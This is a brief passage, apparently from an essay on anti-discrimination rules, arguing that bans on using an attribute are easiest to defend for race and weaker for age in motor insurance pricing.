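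The same reasons can help to decide which attributes a ban should cover. A ban is easiest to defend where people have often been wrong about a group, where a hostile decision-maker would exploit any exception, and where official permission to use the attribute would be an insult. All of this is true of race, but much less of it is true of age in motor insurance, because insurers have good accident records and a higher price insults nobody.
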